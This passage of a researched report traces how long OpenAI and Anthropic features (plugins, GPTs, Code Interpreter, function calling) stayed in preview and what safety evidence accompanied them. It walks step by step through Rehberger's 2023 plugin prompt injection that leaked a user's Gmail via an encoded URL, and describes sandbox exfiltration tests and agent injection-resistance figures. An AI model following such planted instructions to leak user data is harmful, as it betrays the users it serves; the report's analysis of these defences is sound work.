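Later reporting supported Kokotajlo. According to Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*, the Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval. The Journal also reported that an independent member of OpenAI's own board learned of the test from an employee after a board meeting. Altman had attended the meeting without mentioning the test. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* gives a similar account from a book excerpt by the Journal reporter Keach Hagey, so the two probably share a source and should not count as separate confirmations.

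That excerpt also says Altman told OpenAI's directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint safety board had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4, but one director, Helen Toner, later found that it had approved only one. If these accounts are right, a company could bypass the joint board, and OpenAI's directors could not rely on what they heard about its decisions.

In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation in the New Yorker, based on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) summarises their finding that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India through Bing in 2022, without users' knowledge or clearance from the joint board. Tasha McCauley was the director who heard about it after the meeting. Jacob Hilton, the former WebGPT lead, said the incident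 was "kind of completely ignored". Madhyamam adds that Microsoft confirmed, after the New Yorker article appeared, that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India.

Microsoft's confirmation contradicts what Shaw told the Times in 2024, but according to Madhyamam, the company conceded only that the test took place. The claim that the test lacked clearance still rests on the insiders' accounts, which are consistent with one another. It is less clear whether OpenAI objected beforehand. Madhyamam reports both that OpenAI had advised against the test and that its leadership did not know about it at the time. Both can be true only if the advice came from lower down in the company or "leadership" means the directors.

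### Which start date to use

Microsoft told Semafor that it began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using earlier models. If Bing Chat's preview is counted from those first outside users, the wait for open access was well over two years. However, the early models may have had little in common with the 2023 product, and Microsoft did not say whether they could search the web.

The 2022 test is a better candidate for the start of the restricted period, since it used the same model and search engine as the launch version. Its first day is not public. If the chatbot in Gupta's complaint was already running on GPT-4, which is likely but unconfirmed, the test had begun by 23 November 2022. Counting from that date, Bing Chat took at least 162 days to reach open preview instead of 86, and at least 373 to reach general availability instead of 297.

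The launch on 7 February 2023 is still the more useful start date for comparisons with other features, because it is exact and was the first day people could knowingly apply for access. But people in India had been using some version of the chatbot for at least 76 days before then, so 86 and 297 days are minimum figures for how long Microsoft tested it on outside users.

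## Did plugins and GPTs ever reach general availability?

Plugins never reached general availability. OpenAI opened them to selected testers on 23 March 2023 and to all Plus subscribers from 12 May, and still called them a beta when it closed them in spring 2024. It replaced them with GPTs, which are custom versions of ChatGPT that a user sets up for one purpose, not language models like GPT-3 and GPT-4. OpenAI launched GPTs with no alpha and no beta label, so they never had a preview stage. OpenAI is now retiring GPTs too.

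| Feature | Date | Change | Days after first access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plugins | 23 March 2023 | Alpha for people admitted from a waitlist | 0 |
| Plugins | 12 May 2023 | Beta for all Plus subscribers, over a week | 50 |
| Plugins | 19 March 2024 | End of new plugin conversations | 362 |
| Plugins | 9 April 2024 | End of existing conversations | 383 |
| GPTs | 6 November 2023 | Launch for Plus and Enterprise customers, over a week | 0 |
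| GPTs | 10 January 2024 | Opening of the GPT Store | 65 |
| GPTs | 26 October 2026 | End of new GPTs in affected Enterprise workspaces | 1,085 |
| GPTs | 11 December 2026 | Planned date of standard retirement | 1,131 |

### How a plugin worked

A plugin connected ChatGPT to another company's service. The company needed an API, a set of web addresses where other programs can request data or actions, and then wrote two files. The API description listed the requests the service accepted, in a standard format called OpenAPI. The manifest was a short file that named the plugin, linked to the API description and stated what kind of login the service required. In OpenAI's published example, for a to-do list manager, the manifest had one name and description for people and another pair for the model.

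At the start of a conversation, the user chose which plugins to switch on, up to three at a time according to a guide from MIT Sloan. ChatGPT added the documentation for those plugins to the model's prompt, and the model could then use them like any other tool. For example, if the user asked what was left on their to-do list, the model could write a request in the format given in the API description, and ChatGPT passed it to the service. The model might also not use a plugin that the user had switched on.

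This design let outsiders feed text to the model through the plugin's documentation and the service's replies, either of which could carry a prompt injection. The MIT Sloan guide also urged caution when signing up for the services behind plugins, because OpenAI did not verify them directly.

### From 12 plugins to about 1,000

At launch, OpenAI offered plugins from 12 companies, including the travel sites Expedia and KAYAK, the payments company Klarna, the workplace messaging service Slack and the calculation engine Wolfram. It also published the code for a plugin that organisations could run themselves to let ChatGPT search their documents.

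When the beta began seven weeks later, subscribers could choose from more than 70 plugins, according to Neowin's *OpenAI brings 70+ ChatGPT plugins and web search to all ChatGPT Plus*. OpenAI wrote in its 2024 closing notice that the store had just over 1,000 plugins during the beta.

From 12 May any Plus subscriber could install a plugin, but developers who wanted to offer one still had to join a waitlist, Neowin reported. The 50 days in the table therefore measure only the users' wait. There was a safety case for making developers wait longer, because each new plugin added another outside service that could feed text to the model, while each new subscriber only added another person using the existing plugins. OpenAI did not say whether this was why it kept the developers' waitlist.

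Free users never got plugins. Neowin noted in May that OpenAI had not said when free users would get access, and OpenAI never announced free access in its release notes before it shut plugins down.

### What the red team found

OpenAI published more about the risks of plugins at launch than it did about most of the features covered so far. Its own staff and outside collaborators had attacked the system, and OpenAI listed four things they had found that plugins could do if it released them without safeguards:

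- carry out sophisticated prompt injection
- send fraudulent and spam emails
- bypass safety restrictions
- misuse information that ChatGPT sent to the plugin

OpenAI said it was using these findings to design restrictions on risky plugin behaviour, to make it clearer to users when a plugin was running, and to inform its decision to release plugins gradually. It also invited researchers to study the risks and submit their own tests.

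This list is safety evidence because it reports what testers managed to do, but the evidence is limited. OpenAI gave no success rates and did not say how serious each problem was. The list describes plugins without safeguards, so it doesn't show how well the safeguards worked. OpenAI also used the findings to justify a slow start, and published no second round of testing when it opened plugins to all subscribers in May.

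One week after the beta began, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a serious attack was still possible. Willison (2023), a programmer who writes about language models, called it the first working demonstration he had seen of a prompt injection that stole private data through ChatGPT plugins. It ran as follows:

1. The user asked ChatGPT to read a web page with WebPilot, a plugin that fetches pages. The page contained hidden instructions from the attacker.
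2. The model followed the instructions and used the Zapier plugin, which connects to other applications, to fetch the user's latest email from Gmail.
3. It summarised the email in 20 words, encoded the summary and added it to the end of a web address.
4. It used WebPilot again to open that address, which delivered the summary to whoever ran the site.

The last step needed only a page request, which ChatGPT's own browser could also make. The attack also depended on combining plugins, because WebPilot had no access to the user's email and Zapier would not have read the attacker's page. A reviewer who checked each plugin separately could have found both acceptable.

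Rehberger published a screenshot of the result but not the text of the injection, so others could not immediately repeat the attack. Still, it matched two of the red team's four findings, prompt injection and misuse of data, and it worked on a product that OpenAI had just begun giving to every subscriber. OpenAI did not mention the attack in its release notes that month and kept plugins open. Six weeks later, it withdrew browsing over the less harmful problem of paywalled articles.

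### Why plugins closed while still in beta

Plugins never left beta. OpenAI announced in October 2023 that browsing was out of beta, but it never published a similar note for plugins, and it titled its closing notice "Winding down the ChatGPT plugins beta".

From 19 March 2024, users could no longer install plugins or start new conversations with them, and existing plugin conversations ended on 9 April, according to *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, a post on OpenAI's forum. Zapier, one of the 12 launch partners, gave its customers the same two dates, although its notice once gives 1 March instead of 19 March, probably by mistake.

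The panel for switching on beta features also disappeared. In the forum thread *In my Settings menu is no Beta features. Its 6.4.2024* (2024), another user told a subscriber who could not find the panel that ChatGPT no longer had any beta features to list.

OpenAI wrote in a notice, quoted by KnowTechie, that it had used feedback from plugin users to create GPTs and was closing plugins "based on the adoption of GPTs by both users and builders". It also said that GPTs now had "full feature parity" with plugins and included many improvements that plugin users had requested, according to Techopedia's *The End of ChatGPT Plugins*. OpenAI did not cite safety in either statement.

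Signs of weak demand had appeared much earlier. In June 2023, less than four weeks after the beta began, Willison noted that a blog post had quoted Sam Altman saying plugins did not yet have product-market fit, meaning that not enough people had found them worth using. The evidence is second-hand, and the blog's publisher had taken the post down before Willison wrote about it. But it fits Willison's own experience, since he used browsing and the code-running feature every day but had not found a third-party plugin that he kept using.

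Willison also relayed an explanation from another writer, Matt Rickard, who thought chat was the wrong way to reach these services. In his view, people who know what they want can usually get it with a few clicks on the company's website, while people who don't know find it hard to steer a chatbot towards it. If he was right, more plugins would not have helped, and the store's growth to about 1,000 plugins was not a sign of success.

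Plugins most likely stayed in beta because demand was weak, an explanation that OpenAI's public statements support. The company may also have been unwilling to remove the beta label from a feature with a known vulnerability that let attackers steal email, and nothing it published rules this out.

### Why plugins have no time to general availability

OpenAI shut plugins down without ever declaring them generally available. They lasted 362 days before OpenAI closed them to new use, so that figure is not the time they took to reach general availability.

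Browsing left beta after 208 days, and plugins were cancelled after 362. Averaging the two gives 285 days, which is misleading because it treats a cancellation as a late release. Leaving plugins out is also misleading, because a list of only the features that left beta would suggest that every beta eventually ends in a finished product.

The entry for plugins should be "withdrawn from beta after 362 days", with open access for subscribers after 50 days recorded separately. Medical researchers use the same method when they study recovery times and some patients die before recovering. They record which event happened and when, rather than counting a death as a slow recovery or dropping the patient from the study.

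### GPTs and actions

OpenAI launched GPTs on 6 November 2023. A GPT's maker gives it instructions, can upload reference files and chooses which tools it may use. One option is an "action", which connects the GPT to an outside API that the maker specifies. An action therefore does much the same job as a plugin.

GPTs were released much faster than plugins. OpenAI wrote that Plus and Enterprise customers could start creating GPTs that week. There was no waitlist or alpha. The change was even larger for builders, since developers had needed an invitation to make a plugin, but any subscriber could now connect ChatGPT to an outside service.

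GPTs as a product had no preview, but the ability to call other companies' services had been in limited testing through plugins since March, 228 days before GPTs launched. All Plus subscribers had had it for most of that time. OpenAI could reasonably have treated plugins as the trial run for actions, but it did not make that argument in its release note or report any findings from the plugin beta. The note suggested using GPTs to learn the rules of a board game, teach children maths or design stickers.

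With plugins, each user chose which services to combine in a conversation, as in the set-up that Rehberger exploited, whereas a GPT's maker chooses its actions in advance. This could make dangerous combinations rarer, because a careful maker can test the whole set, but users must rely on the judgement of someone they may not know.

One of the red team's findings in March 2023 was that information sent to a plugin could be misused, and that risk remains with GPTs. OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT*, a help page from late October 2026, warned that a GPT with actions may send relevant parts of a user's message to an outside service, and that OpenAI does not audit or control what the service does with them. ChatGPT may ask the user to approve a request before sending it, depending on how the maker set up the GPT and on the type of action. OpenAI left part of the risk to users, advising them to use only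 GPTs connected to services they trust.

### The late Store and the closed door

In its November 2023 launch note, OpenAI promised to open the GPT Store "later this month" so that people could showcase their GPTs and earn money from them. The Store opened on 10 January 2024, 65 days after the launch and almost six weeks later than promised. People could still use GPTs during the delay because makers could already share them, but other people's GPTs were harder to find. When the Store opened, OpenAI described its leaderboard and categories in the release notes but did not mention payments to makers.

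In early December 2023, OpenAI told GPT makers that unexpected events had kept it busy and that it would delay the GPT Store until early the next year. It did not name the events, but its board had dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, on 17 November and reinstated him within a week. Nothing in the message suggests that OpenAI had found a safety problem with GPTs.

OpenAI also stopped selling new Plus subscriptions for about a month from mid-November. Altman announced the pause on X and said that the surge in use after the company's developer conference, where it had launched GPTs, had exceeded its capacity. In this case, access was restricted because of a shortage of computing power.

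Every existing Plus subscriber could use GPTs, which meets the definition of open access, but for a month nobody else could subscribe. Someone who decided to sign up on 20 November was in much the same position as someone on a waitlist. The pause in new subscriptions also kept these people from every other feature that OpenAI reserved for Plus customers, and the dates in the release notes don't reflect it. Free users had to wait until May 2024 to use GPTs.

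### The retirement of GPTs

On 11 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it planned to retire custom GPTs on all ChatGPT plans. It had stopped people from making new ones on personal accounts at least 24 days earlier, because a user quoted that rule on OpenAI's forum on 18 August, in the thread *Custom GPT does not reuse an Action response on the next user* (2026).

Companies had longer. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*, OpenAI disabled the creation of GPTs in affected Enterprise workspaces on 26 October, as it had said in September that it would. It exempted FedRAMP workspaces, which meet a US government security standard for cloud services. Existing GPTs continue to work until they are retired, on 11 December 2026 for most of these customers. In late October OpenAI gave 11 February 2027 as the retirement date for FedRAMP workspaces and for customers with an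 approved deferral. Edu workspaces follow their own notices.

A GPT's retirement date depends on where someone made it as well as who is using it. According to OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ*, a person with a free account may lose a public GPT because its maker works at a company on the Enterprise schedule, and may not get access to the replacement.

OpenAI calls the replacements "plugins", but they are a different product from the plugins of 2023. A new plugin can contain "skills" (reusable instructions and resources for a task), a connection to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for linking models to other software, or both. It can work in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI declared skills generally available on 9 July 2026, in a note for Enterprise and Edu customers. That declaration covers one component of the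 new plugins, so the 2023 plugins' preview still has no end date.

OpenAI's stated reason for the change is that plugins combine instructions, reference files and connected apps. Like the reason for the 2024 closure, this one concerns the product. The company did not report that GPTs had caused harm or that the new plugins had proved safer in tests.

When a maker moves a GPT to the plugin format, its instructions become a skill and its files carry over, but old conversations do not, and the new plugin starts out private, according to THE Journal's *OpenAI Getting Rid of Custom GPTs and Moving to Plugin Architecture* (2026). Custom actions do not transfer automatically, so makers whose GPTs call outside services may have to rebuild those connections with an existing app or their own MCP server.

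## How long did Code Interpreter take?

OpenAI gave Code Interpreter to testers on 23 March 2023, along with browsing and other companies' plugins. Plus subscribers waited 105 days for it, about twice as long as for the other two, and free users waited 433 days. OpenAI also blocked code running in the tool from accessing the internet. In mid-2026 that ban still applied in ordinary chats, with a few exceptions.

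### How it worked

Code Interpreter let ChatGPT write and run Python programs and use their output. This suited tasks that language models do unreliably on their own, such as adding a long column of numbers.

For example, a user could upload a sales spreadsheet and ask for a chart. The model wrote code to open the file, and OpenAI's software ran the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment with some temporary disk space. If the code failed, the model could read the error message and try again. The user could download the finished chart.

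The session stayed open throughout the conversation, up to a time limit, so later code could use data that earlier code had loaded. OpenAI also capped the computing resources each session could use. In early user studies, the company had found the feature especially useful for maths, data analysis and converting files between formats.

### From testers to free users

| Date | Change | Days after first access |
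|---|---|---|
| 23 March 2023 | Alpha for people admitted from a waitlist | 0 |
| 6 July 2023 | Beta for all Plus subscribers, over a week | 105 |
| 28 August 2023 | Unlimited use in ChatGPT Enterprise | 158 |
| Between August 2023 and April 2024 | End of the beta switch | 133 to about 380 |
| 29 May 2024 | Free users | 433 |

The end of the beta is hard to date because OpenAI's release notes have no entry for it. On 3 August 2023, OpenAI still called the feature a beta in a note telling Plus subscribers that they could now upload several files at once. It may have removed the feature's switch from the beta panel on 17 October 2023, when browsing left beta, but it mentioned only browsing that day. On 10 January 2024, it listed the feature without a beta label among the tools in its new Team plan. The switch had probably gone by then, although OpenAI might have left the label out because it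 was advertising the plan. The switch and the rest of the beta panel had certainly gone by early April 2024.

OpenAI renamed Code Interpreter "Advanced Data Analysis" when it launched ChatGPT Enterprise, which makes the tool's history harder to trace. Searching the release notes for the old name turns up little after that launch. The new name never fully replaced the old one. On 10 December 2024, OpenAI published a picture of the settings for custom GPTs in which the tool was still called Code Interpreter, and three days later it wrote "Advanced data analysis" in a note about another feature.

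### Why it took longer than browsing

In its release notes, OpenAI gave no reason for the longer wait. In July it told subscribers what the feature did and how to switch it on. Datanami's *OpenAI Releases ChatGPT Code Interpreter, 'Your Personal Data Analyst'* (2023) covered the precautions OpenAI had taken, but the description of the sandbox it quoted was the one OpenAI had published in March.

A shortage of computing capacity could explain the delay. Each conversation needed its own running environment, which had to stay available between messages, whereas a browser only had to fetch pages. OpenAI was also limiting GPT-4 messages that spring. On 19 July, 13 days after the Code Interpreter beta began, it doubled subscribers' cap to 40 messages every three hours. The timing is consistent with a capacity shortage, but OpenAI did not connect the higher cap to Code Interpreter's release.

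Security is an equally plausible explanation for the length of the preview. OpenAI wrote in March that its primary consideration was to sandbox the code properly. WebGPT had only a short list of commands, but Code Interpreter ran whatever code the model wrote, on OpenAI's own machines, and curious users were sure to ask for programs that tested the sandbox's limits. Checking that a sandbox can withstand such programs takes time, but OpenAI published no results from any such checks.

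The extra time might also have gone into ordinary product work, such as handling uploads and downloads. Lack of interest is the least likely reason. Willison was already using the feature every day in June 2023, and after the July release Wharton professor Ethan Mollick called it "a coder who works for you", according to Datanami.

The risk of harm to third parties doesn't explain the order in which OpenAI released the three features. Code Interpreter could not contact anyone, yet it took about twice as long to reach every subscriber as plugins, which could read a user's email and place orders with other companies. If security did cause the delay, OpenAI was probably more worried about its own servers than about third parties.

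OpenAI also did not hold Code Interpreter back when browsing went wrong. It began the beta three days after it withdrew browsing.

### Free access in May 2024

OpenAI introduced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 and announced that free users would get several formerly paid tools over the following weeks: web search, data analysis, file uploads, questions about photos, GPTs and memory. On 29 May, 16 days later, OpenAI posted that all free users now had these tools except memory, which did not reach them until September. *OpenAI makes ChatGPT-4o's advanced tools available to users in free tier* (Shivam, 2024) dates the post to 30 May, presumably because it was already the next day in India.

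Free users got less than subscribers. They could use other people's GPTs but not make their own, and could send only about ten messages to GPT-4o before ChatGPT switched them to GPT-3.5, according to Tom's Guide. OpenAI wrote that the limit would vary with usage and demand. It offered the tools only with GPT-4o, so users who reached the limit presumably lost the tools until it reset.

Free users have open access to data analysis, but OpenAI has never entirely removed the separate cap on it, which has outlasted GPT-3.5. In its 2026 help page *ChatGPT free tier FAQ*, OpenAI warned that free accounts can have usage limits on data analysis and file uploads on top of the main chat limit.

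OpenAI wrote that it opened the tools because of its mission to make advanced AI available to as many people as possible. Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer, said at the event that people needed "an intuitive feel for what the technology can do", according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Rolls Out Next Evolution of ChatGPT* (2024). Altman wrote in *GPT-4o*, a post on his personal blog, that putting very capable tools in people's hands for free, or at a great price, was a key part of the mission. He added that OpenAI was a business and would find plenty of other things to charge for, which would help pay for the free service.

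None of this explains the date, because OpenAI had the same mission in 2023, when it limited the tools to subscribers. *OpenAI debuts a speedier model for powering ChatGPT and more free features* (Metz and Ghaffary, 2024) gives two better explanations. The new model was faster and cheaper to run than its predecessor, and OpenAI was trying to keep its lead in a crowded market. It held its event the day before Google's annual developer conference, where Google was expected to announce its own AI products.

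The need for a cheaper model already seemed the most likely reason free users waited for browsing, and the evidence is stronger here because OpenAI opened three very different tools to them at once. By then, subscribers had had browsing for 383 days, Code Interpreter for 328 and GPTs for 205. Browsing reads web pages, Code Interpreter runs code and GPTs can pass data to outside companies. These carry different risks, so separate safety reviews would be unlikely to finish on the same day. OpenAI could open all three together if the main obstacle was the cost of the model they ran on.

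By then OpenAI had more than a year of experience with outside users, but in its May post it reported no findings from that experience, about misuse or anything else.

### The ban on internet access

In March 2023 OpenAI blocked code in the sandbox from reaching the internet. It acknowledged that this made the feature less useful, but called the ban "the right initial tradeoff" and pointed to plugins as the safer way to connect its models to the outside world. The word "initial" implied that OpenAI might relax the ban later, but it gave no date or condition.

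The ban also limits the damage from a prompt injection. If a hidden instruction in an uploaded document gets the model to write a program that sends the user's files to an attacker, the program fails because it has no network connection.

ChatGPT users could first run Python with network access on 10 December 2024, 628 days after the ban began, using a "Run" button that OpenAI had added to Canvas, a side panel for editing documents and code. Willison (2024), in *ChatGPT Canvas can make API requests now, but it's complicated*, found that the button ran Python in the user's own web browser, not in OpenAI's sandbox. He saw a warning that the code could make network requests and that he should review it before continuing.

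Canvas code could not open uploaded files, and it could contact only sites that accept requests from other sites' pages. But Willison thought an attacker might still get ChatGPT to write Canvas code that leaked private details from the conversation. OpenAI did not mention network access in that day's release note. The original sandbox stayed offline, so ChatGPT users could run Python in Canvas with limited network access or in the sandbox with none.

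#### Codex and the ChatGPT agent

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had the first code environment on the company's own servers to gain internet access. OpenAI launched Codex in ChatGPT on 16 May 2025. *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) states that each agent ran in a sandboxed container with no internet access. OpenAI offered internet access on 3 June, 18 days after the launch and 803 days after it first barred Code Interpreter from the internet.

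Codex's internet access was off by default. Users could turn it on separately for each project environment and restrict which sites Codex contacted and which types of request it sent. Maginative's *OpenAI's Codex Gets a Major Upgrade* reported that developers had been asking for it since launch, because it would let Codex install the software a project depends on and run tests that need a live server.

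OpenAI was unusually open about the danger of giving Codex internet access. In a post quoted in *Codex agent internet access* (Willison, 2025), Sam Altman wrote that there were "complex tradeoffs" and that people should read about the risks carefully. OpenAI's documentation, *Agent internet access*, describes an attack in which Codex runs a script as asked, and the script sends details of the user's latest code change to a stranger's server. It advises users to allow only trusted sites and as little access as the job needs. The warning gives no figure for how often such attacks succeed, and OpenAI left customers to decide whether to allow access.

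Six weeks later, on 17 July 2025, OpenAI was stricter with ChatGPT agent, which could browse, fill in forms and run commands on a virtual computer. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the only network requests the agent's command line could make were GET requests to download images or certain datasets, such as commonly used official government data. OpenAI listed this restriction among its defences against prompt injection and wrote that it might revisit it.

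The system card also includes a kind of measurement that was missing in 2023. When the agent used its visual browser, the model ignored irrelevant instructions in 95% of test cases. It resisted only 67% of attacks that required it to fetch private data before leaking it. These figures cover the model without OpenAI's other safeguards, and they do not cover the command line. Still, failing a third of the data-fetching tests is a good reason to keep the model's network access narrow, and *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) acknowledged that the product's overall risk was higher than before.

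#### The ordinary sandbox

The sandbox in ordinary chats changed later. On 26 January 2026, 1,040 days after the ban began, Willison (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files* that the sandbox had gained two indirect routes to the internet. He could find no announcement of the upgrade but thought it had happened in the previous few months, and he confirmed that free accounts had it too.

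One route was for software packages, the ready-made code that programmers add to their own. When a program in the sandbox requested a package, a server inside OpenAI supplied it. The other route was a download tool that copied files from the web into the sandbox. The program itself still could not contact outside sites.

Willison tested whether an attacker could use the download tool to steal data. He asked ChatGPT to add extra information to the end of a web address and download from it, and the tool rejected the request because the address had not already appeared in the conversation. This restriction blocks the trick Rehberger used against plugins in 2023, in which the model wrote stolen data into a new address. Willison concluded that the design was probably safe, but wanted a professional security researcher to attack it harder. He found no official documentation of the new features,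 so OpenAI's reason for adding them and any tests it ran first are unknown.

The sandbox still had no direct internet access in mid-2026. In July a ChatGPT subscriber reported on OpenAI's forum that the model kept trying to fetch web pages from inside the sandbox and failing (*ChatGPT 5.6 uses the offline Python/shell sandbox to do HTTP requests*). Another user reproduced the fault. In one case ChatGPT's activity log showed Apple's documentation as accessed, although the request had failed. The subscriber asked OpenAI to connect the sandbox to the internet or, failing that, to make the model use its search tool.

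OpenAI still told users around the start of August 2026, on the help page *Data analysis with ChatGPT*, that ChatGPT's Python environment could not make external web requests. By then the "initial" tradeoff of blocking these requests had lasted more than three years, nearly three times as long as free users had waited for Code Interpreter.

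## Why did function calling have almost no preview?

On 13 June 2023 OpenAI launched function calling, which lets developers connect a model to their own software. It had no waitlist or beta label of its own, and anyone building on the GPT-3.5 Turbo model could use it that day. ChatGPT subscribers had waited 50 days for plugins, which did a similar job.

Function calling probably had almost no preview partly because the customer's program carries out the action, which gave OpenAI less to worry about. However, Anthropic's version worked the same way and took 191 days to reach general availability.

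### How a function call works

Suppose a developer is building an assistant that can send email, and a user types, "Email Anya to see if she wants to get coffee next Friday". The request is one of OpenAI's examples.

1. The developer's program sends the model this message along with a description of a function named send_email, which needs a recipient and a body. The description is in JSON Schema, a standard format for specifying structured data.
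2. The model replies with the function's name and the two inputs filled in. No email has gone out yet.
3. The program reads the reply and decides what to do. It can send the email, refuse, or show the user the draft first.
4. The program gives the model the result, such as a confirmation or an error message.
5. The model tells the user what happened.

OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) explained that the company had trained new versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo to recognise when a function was needed and to reply in the right format. Developers don't always need to run the function. For example, a developer who wants a list of everyone mentioned in a Wikipedia article can define a function that takes such a list and just keep the list the model fills in.

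### The dates, and the GPT-4 waitlist

| Feature | Date | Change | Days after start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 for developers | 14 March 2023 | Waitlist | 0 |
| GPT-4 for developers | 6 July 2023 | Open to existing paying developers | 114 |
| OpenAI function calling | 13 June 2023 | Launch without a preview | 0 |
| Anthropic tool use | 21 November 2023 | Beta for a few partners | 0 |
| Anthropic tool use | 4 April 2024 | Public beta | 135 |
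| Anthropic tool use | 30 May 2024 | General availability | 191 |
| OpenAI Assistants API | 6 November 2023 | Beta for all developers | 0 |
| OpenAI Assistants API | 26 August 2026 | Withdrawal | 1,024 |

Developers who wanted to use function calling with GPT-4 still needed access to GPT-4. OpenAI had given the model to ChatGPT Plus subscribers on the day it announced it, but asked developers to join a waitlist, as it explained in the forum post *GPT-4 is OpenAI's most advanced system (and it's here...)*. OpenAI told applicants it would send invitations gradually "to balance capacity with demand", according to a confirmation email that one applicant copied into a robotics forum thread, *How long is GPT4 wait list*. It gave priority to developers who had already built with its models or had contributed tests that it accepted.

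In its June post, OpenAI said it would invite many more people over the coming weeks and intended to remove the waitlist. It did so 23 days later, on 6 July (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI launches its GPT-4 API into general availability*, 2023). Developers with a history of successful payments got access that day, and OpenAI planned to admit new developers by the end of the month.

OpenAI gave commercial and technical reasons in July. It wrote in *GPT-4 API general availability* that millions of developers had requested access since March. It declared GPT-3.5 Turbo generally available the same day, citing "stability and readiness" for large-scale use, and said it would raise GPT-4 usage limits "depending on compute availability". It reported no findings about misuse during the waitlist.

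A shortage of chips probably explains most of the 114-day waitlist for GPT-4. Habib (2023) reported in *OpenAI's plans according to Sam Altman* that Altman told about 20 developers that spring that the shortage was delaying many of OpenAI's short-term plans. The waitlist therefore rationed GPT-4, and it delayed function calling only for people who wanted to use that model.

### What OpenAI told developers about the risk

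OpenAI said it launched function calling to "more reliably connect GPT's capabilities with external tools and APIs". It did not explain why there was no preview, but in the same post it wrote, without giving details, that it had "learned much about making tools and language models work together safely" since the plugin alpha.

OpenAI also acknowledged that prompt injection was still unsolved, citing a proof-of-concept exploit that worked through a tool's output. It did not name the exploit in its text, but Rehberger had published his attack on plugins less than four weeks earlier. In the email example, the danger arises at step 4 if the program also passes incoming mail from strangers to the model.

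OpenAI said it was working on mitigations and gave developers two pieces of advice:

- use information only from trusted tools
- ask the user to confirm before any action with real-world impact, such as sending an email, posting online or making a purchase

Both were recommendations, not conditions of access, so a developer could still write a program that ran every request automatically. Unusually for a company opening a feature, OpenAI cited safety evidence, but the evidence was a reason for caution, and OpenAI used it to warn customers rather than to justify the launch.

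In its July post, OpenAI added that the format developers used for function calling lowered the risk of prompt injection by keeping instructions structurally separate from the user's text. It gave no measurement of how much this helped.

### Did function calling replace the plan for plugins?

When OpenAI launched plugins in March 2023, it planned to let developers use them in their own products "after an alpha period". It released function calling 82 days after that launch, giving developers most of what it had planned. They could build a chatbot that called outside services, which OpenAI compared to ChatGPT plugins.

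Developers did not get the plugins themselves. A ChatGPT subscriber could pick a finished plugin from the store, but a developer using function calling had to describe each function and write the code to run it. OpenAI never announced that function calling had replaced plugins in the API, but before June it had apparently dropped its original plan to offer them there. According to Habib, Altman said he did not expect plugins to come to the API any time soon. Altman thought many companies had believed they wanted their apps inside ChatGPT when "what they really wanted was ChatGPT in their apps".

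If that was the demand, function calling met it better than plugins would have. We can reasonably say it replaced plugins in practice, although the evidence for OpenAI's thinking is one attendee's summary of a meeting.

Function calling arguably did have a preview, because OpenAI had already tested the basic arrangement with plugins. If the trial is counted from the plugin alpha, it lasted 82 days, mostly with ChatGPT subscribers rather than the developers who would later use function calling.

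### Anthropic's slower start

Anthropic called the same mechanism "tool use". The public beta opened on 4 April 2024 and general availability followed 56 days later, on 30 May, but Anthropic had already announced the feature on 21 November 2023. In *Introducing Claude 2.1* (2023), the company wrote that it had added tool use "by popular demand" as a beta feature in "early development". Willison (2023), in a note also titled *Introducing Claude 2.1*, reported the next day that only a "very limited set of partners" could try it. Most developers waited 135 days from the announcement until the public beta gave them access.

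The April date comes from the label "tools-2024-04-04", which developers had to include in each request to use the beta, according to Anthropic's documentation page *Tool use (function calling)*. Anthropic described the feature as "production-ready" but warned that it might release several beta versions before the final one. Developers could not yet use the feature with streaming, which delivers a reply piece by piece as the model writes it, or through Amazon's and Google's cloud services.

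Anthropic had filled both gaps by 30 May, when it removed the beta requirement on all three platforms, according to its *Release notes*. Its announcement, *Claude can now use tools*, also introduced a way to make the model use a particular tool and quoted three customers. One of them, the education company StudyFetch, reported a 42% increase in positive feedback after adding tool use to its AI tutor.

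These are reasons to think the product was finished and customers liked it, but Anthropic reported no findings about harm or misuse in the announcement. Its beta documentation gave one performance figure, accuracy above 90% even with hundreds of simple tools, and explained how to handle tool failures and missing inputs. The documentation did not mention prompt injection, which OpenAI had warned developers about ten months earlier.

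### The Assistants API: open at once, never finished

OpenAI's Assistants API is almost the opposite case. OpenAI described it in *New models and developer products announced at DevDay* (2023) as "in beta and available to all developers starting today". It stored conversations for developers and could call their functions. It also came with Code Interpreter and a document search tool called Retrieval, which both ran on OpenAI's machines.

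OpenAI said it would use feedback to keep building "over the coming weeks", but the beta lasted almost three years. A second version in April 2024 was also a beta, according to *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of retired products. OpenAI never declared either version generally available. Developers were still labelling their requests as beta when the service closed.

In March 2025 OpenAI introduced the Responses API as the successor to the Assistants API, which it planned to close in mid-2026. OpenAI wrote in *New tools for building agents* (2025) that feedback from the beta had helped it make the new service "more flexible, faster, and easier to use". It gave formal notice in August 2025, after the Responses API had matched the old service's features, and shut the Assistants API down on 26 August 2026, the date confirmed in its *Assistants migration guide*. As with plugins, OpenAI did not cite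 safety as a reason for the closure.

Companies had come to depend on the Assistants API even though it was labeled beta. In the forum thread *Recovering an Assistant's instructions after the Assistants API shutdown* (2026), a developer wrote that the closure had taken down a help bot whose instructions existed nowhere else. Another complained that OpenAI had announced the closure but never specifically warned that it would delete customers' content. Some customers moved their instructions to reusable prompts, OpenAI's suggested replacement, but soon had to move them again because OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it would retire reusable prompts too.

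The long beta did not restrict who could use the service. It mainly meant that OpenAI had not settled on the design.

### Does it matter who carries out the action?

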